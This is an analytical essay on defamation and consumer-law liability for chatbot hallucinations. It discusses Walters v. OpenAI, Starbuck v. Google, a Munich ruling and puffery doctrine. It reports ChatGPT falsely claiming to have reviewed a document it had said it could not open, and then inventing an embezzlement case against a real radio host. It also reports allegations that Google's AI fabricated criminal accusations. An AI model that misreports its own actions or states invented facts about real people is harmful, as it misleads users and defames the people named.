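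OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes the exchange. Riehl first pasted in sections of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them correctly. He then started a new conversation and gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and couldn't read the file. When he entered the link again, it apologised, claimed to have reviewed the document and described a case about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer. On the third attempt, it named the treasurer as Mark Walters, a radio host whom Riehl had known for more than a decade. None of this was true. Walters had never been the treasurer, and the foundation hadn't accused him of anything.

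Riehl searched online for the accusation and found nothing. He looked up the case number ChatGPT had given him, which belonged to an unrelated case. When he asked for news reports, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge stopped in September 2021. He then rang the head of the foundation, who told him the story was invented. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, it took him about an hour and a half to establish this.

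Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. He had to show, among other things, that a reader could reasonably have understood the output as stating actual facts about him. OpenAI replied that it had warned Riehl repeatedly. Its terms of use mentioned incorrect output about real people, users saw a warning when they signed up or logged in, and a line below the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." These warnings are about accuracy. The closest to a warning about tone was in the announcement of ChatGPT's release, where OpenAI conceded that the chatbot sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

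In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have concluded that the output communicated actual facts. She also ruled against Walters on fault and damages, which do not depend on how a reader interprets the output.

### What "in Riehl's position" includes

Cason's order, quoted at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a user who knew from past experience that ChatGPT gives "flat-out fictional responses" and who had received the repeated disclaimers. Cason wrote that such a user would not have believed the output was stating facts about Walters "without attempting to verify it".

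She also relied on what ChatGPT had told Riehl during the exchange. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) points out that ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't open the link and had no information about the period when the foundation sued. Unlike a general notice, these warnings contradicted the answer it went on to give. If a neighbour says he hasn't read a letter and a minute later tells you what is in it, you doubt him because he has contradicted himself, however sure he sounds. A user who asks when the Humber Bridge opened and is wrongly told "1978" usually has no contradiction to notice.

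Riehl could also check the answer, because he had the real complaint and already knew that Walters had no role in the foundation's finances.

Suppose the manager of a radio station, who has never used ChatGPT, asks it whether Walters has ever been in legal trouble. She sees the disclaimer below the text box only if she looks there. She has no past experience of invented answers, no complaint to compare and no friend to call. Cason's finding doesn't cover her, because she lacks nearly everything that made Riehl's doubt reasonable. Showing that the disclaimer alone is enough would take a further argument, and experiments give little reason to expect much from a disclaimer that is always on screen.

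Some lawyers have nevertheless read the ruling more broadly. Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies* describes it as holding that the output had no defamatory meaning because users are explicitly warned about inaccuracy. Eric Goldman's blog is more careful, saying that if disclaimers alone were enough, such lawsuits would be pointless, and that so weak a case offers only limited guidance.

### How far Riehl believed it

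Riehl's own testimony makes it harder to treat him as the model of an informed reader. In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Walters's lawyer, Monroe (2025), quotes him as calling the statements "very convincing" and saying that he was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". He also testified that he hadn't believed ChatGPT when it said it had no internet access, because it had made convincing statements that it did.

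OpenAI's lawyers chose different quotations, in which Riehl called the output wrong and nonsensical. But OpenAI concedes in a footnote that he suspected at one point that ChatGPT was describing another lawsuit against Walters that it had found in non-public files. The two sets of quotations are reasonably consistent. Riehl rejected what ChatGPT said about the document he had, but he wavered on whether there might be a second case, which he couldn't check immediately, even though he knew that the tool made things up.

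So even this reader seems to have been protected more by his knowledge of the subject than by his knowledge of chatbots. His testimony doesn't show that the tone was what nearly persuaded him. ChatGPT had also supplied the full text of an invented complaint, and that much legal detail can be convincing in any tone.

The two sides also disagreed about what kind of caution changes a reader's understanding. OpenAI cited earlier rulings in which careful wording within a statement had stopped it from counting as a factual claim, including one about a text full of phrases such as "could" and "we believe". Monroe replied that OpenAI had given only generic disclaimers and had presented the claims about Walters as fact. He compared ChatGPT to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but…". The comparison is too favourable to ChatGPT, because the gossip attaches her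 doubt to a specific rumour.

### Later courts and other readers

In July 2026 a Delaware judge declined to extend Cason's reasoning to a much larger and vaguer group of readers. Robby Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker, alleges that Google's AI products invented a criminal record for him and accusations of sexual assault against him. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, citing *Walters* and arguing that its accuracy warnings would stop any reasonable person from relying on the output.

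Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, called *Walters* "inapposite". Cason had decided *Walters* after both sides had gathered evidence about what one man saw and knew. In Starbuck's case, nobody had yet established which disclaimers Google displayed, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. Adams left the effect of the disclaimers for a later stage of the case.

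She also noted that Delaware law doesn't require proof that anyone actually believed a defamatory statement. In Georgia, by contrast, Riehl's disbelief had counted in OpenAI's favour.

Starbuck says that one woman asked him whether a Google tool was right that people had accused him of assault, and that another person said they believed he had joined the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Adams observed that the two evidently hadn't dismissed the claims at once. But at this stage a Delaware court has to assume that Starbuck's allegations are true, and he needs to show only that his case is possible, so Adams did not find that reasonable readers believed the claims.

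Starbuck alleges that Google's AI generated an admission that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system he accused of routinely making things up. Adams accepted only that the figure might be true. It may be accurate, or it may be another example of confident wording, since "2,843,917" sounds much more like something looked up than "a few million" does.

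A German case came even closer to the cancellation argument. Two Munich publishers complained that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, had linked them to scams. According to a press account quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026), one summary opened with the statement that yes, the company was known for dubious business practices. Google argued in court that users could check the linked sources and generally knew not to trust AI output blindly, which is roughly step 3 of the argument.

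*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that the Munich court granted a temporary injunction against Google in May 2026. The court held that someone who makes a statement isn't normally excused because further research could disprove it. The decision concerns liability, and the court could accept that most users are wary and still rule against Google, so it is poor evidence about how people read the summaries.

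According to Inforrm, a British media law blog, Cason's finding may become harder to sustain as people trust AI more, despite disclaimers. A reasonable user would then believe chatbots more readily, even though the law had not changed. In 2023 a sensible person might have treated a chatbot's claim as a curiosity. If she now uses one at work every day and finds it nearly always right, it is sensible for her to believe it most of the time, so the reasonable user becomes easier to mislead when it is wrong.

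### The average consumer and the credulous one

Consumer law has had to choose a reader for much longer, because advertisers also address everyone at once. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, normally uses an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The test isn't statistical, and judges may decide how such a person would typically react without commissioning a survey. The average consumer is therefore closer to the reasonable user than to the median user.

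In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that the definition of the average consumer allows for constraints on people's decisions, such as cognitive biases. A consumer could therefore count as well informed about chatbots and still give too much weight to a confident answer.

Under Article 5(3) of the directive, courts judge some practices by their effect on the average member of a vulnerable group. This applies when a practice is likely to distort the economic behaviour of only a clearly identifiable group, whose members are particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee this. Such a person resembles the foreseeable novice, but the provision would fit users of assistants badly. Almost everyone is new to some subject, so novices aren't a clearly identifiable group. And a first-time user who reads a date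 stated without hedging as she would read one from a person isn't especially credulous, because reading people this way has served her well all her life.

The directive also concerns what people do as consumers, such as paying for a subscription. It doesn't cover copying the wrong year onto a school worksheet, even if the chatbot's confident tone was the reason.

The same paragraph ends by allowing advertisers to make exaggerated statements or statements not meant to be taken literally. This is odd because credulous people are the most likely to take an exaggeration literally. The usual way to reconcile the two is to suppose that some exaggerations are so obvious that even the vulnerable group sees through them. A defender of the cancellation argument would have to show that a confident tone is just as obviously an exaggeration.

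Under its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, the US Federal Trade Commission asks whether a practice is likely to mislead consumers, acting reasonably in the circumstances, about something that affects their choices. If a seller targets a particular group, the Commission considers the practice from the perspective of an ordinary member of that group; its example is a supposed cure marketed to the terminally ill.

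Under the American statement, reasonable people can also read the same words differently. A practice can be deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, even if most people, including the most sophisticated, read it correctly. In the example with the invented assistant, the 40% who read it like a neighbour would easily count as a significant minority, so the assistant could be deceptive even though the other 60% read it correctly. The Commission sets a limit by quoting a remark from an earlier decision that the name "Danish pastry" isn't deceptive just because a few misguided souls may believe it all comes from Denmark.

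It is similarly wary of corrections in small print. Accurate information in the body of an advertisement may not cure a false headline, because a reasonable person may read only the headline. The notice under a chatbot's text box may likewise go unread, because the user came for the answer.

### The Italian case on DeepSeek

In June 2025, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese company DeepSeek. It was investigating whether DeepSeek warned users clearly, immediately and intelligibly enough that its chatbot could hallucinate, meaning produce inaccurate or invented information. The authority assumed that some users didn't already know this, or at least that DeepSeek couldn't count on their knowing it.

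By January 2026 the authority had closed the case after accepting binding commitments from DeepSeek to make its warnings more transparent and easier to understand. It made no finding that the company had broken the law, so the case didn't settle what an average Italian consumer believes about chatbots. The dispute also concerned warnings about inaccuracy rather than the chatbot's tone.

The authority asked for clearer warnings on the service itself, even though DeepSeek had been in the news around the world for months and chatbots' errors had been in the news for years. This suggests that the authority did not think general awareness was enough to inform every user.

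### Puffery

The closest legal parallel to the cancellation argument is puffery, the doctrine that sellers may praise their goods in vague, inflated terms because nobody takes such praise seriously. A café can advertise its coffee as the best in the world without having compared it with others. The Federal Trade Commission says in its statement that it generally won't pursue such obvious exaggeration.

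Judge Learned Hand gave the classic justification for the doctrine in *Vulcan Metals v. Simmons*, a 1918 case about the sale of a vacuum cleaner business. He wrote that neither party usually believes a seller's opinion of his own goods, "and each knows it". That is very close to common knowledge, the same basis as Albert Carr's defence of bluffing. But Hand had in mind two parties on a roughly equal footing. He thought the case was different when a buyer could reasonably rely on the seller's opinion, as someone with no experience of the goods might have to. His justification also didn't cover statements of fact, so a claim that nobody had yet put the machine on the market could still be a misrepresentation, however much boasting surrounded it.

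"The Humber Bridge opened in 1978" isn't puffery on this definition. It's precise, anyone can check it, and the user asked for it because she wanted to rely on it. People don't always separate a puff from the claims that come with it, which weakens the defense that only the tone is the puff. In 2000, an American appeals court held in *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* that "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, but that it took on a factual meaning once Papa John's had run advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut hadn't shown that the slogan affected what people bought. An assistant's tone likewise almost always accompanies a specific claim.

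The doctrine assumes that readers recognise exaggeration and that exaggeration they recognise doesn't affect them. Psychologists and advertising researchers can test both assumptions.

Rotfeld and Rotzoll, in *Is Advertising Puffery Believed?* (1980), asked people about both factual claims and puffs in national television commercials. Many participants believed the puffs. This undermines the first assumption, although viewers may have become more cynical since then. It also suggests that lawyers and judges, who deal with sales talk for a living, overestimate how easily others recognize it. People who write about AI may similarly overestimate how easily others recognize a chatbot's overconfidence.

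Cowley's *Processing Exaggerated Advertising Claims* (2006) is more important for the cancellation argument because it tests the second assumption. Her participants could tell that exaggerated claims were less credible than factual ones. They still rated a brand more favourably after reading exaggerated claims about it, so recognising the exaggeration hadn't removed its effect.

One possible explanation comes from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who argued that people briefly accept a statement while understanding it and reject it only afterwards, with some effort. If they are tired or busy, they may not fully reject it. A user who reads "1978" could similarly take the date as known and then correct too little for the tone.

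However, liking a brand isn't the same as believing a date. An advertisement can make a car seem glamorous without changing what anyone thinks of its engine, and there is much less to like about a bridge's opening year. Cowley's result therefore can't show that people who know about an assistant's overconfidence still believe its flat answers too readily. But it does undercut the law of puffery's assumption that reasonable people aren't swayed by claims they know are empty. A reasonable user may still be swayed by a tone she knows is empty, so choosing her as the reader doesn't by itself decide the matter in the defender's favour.
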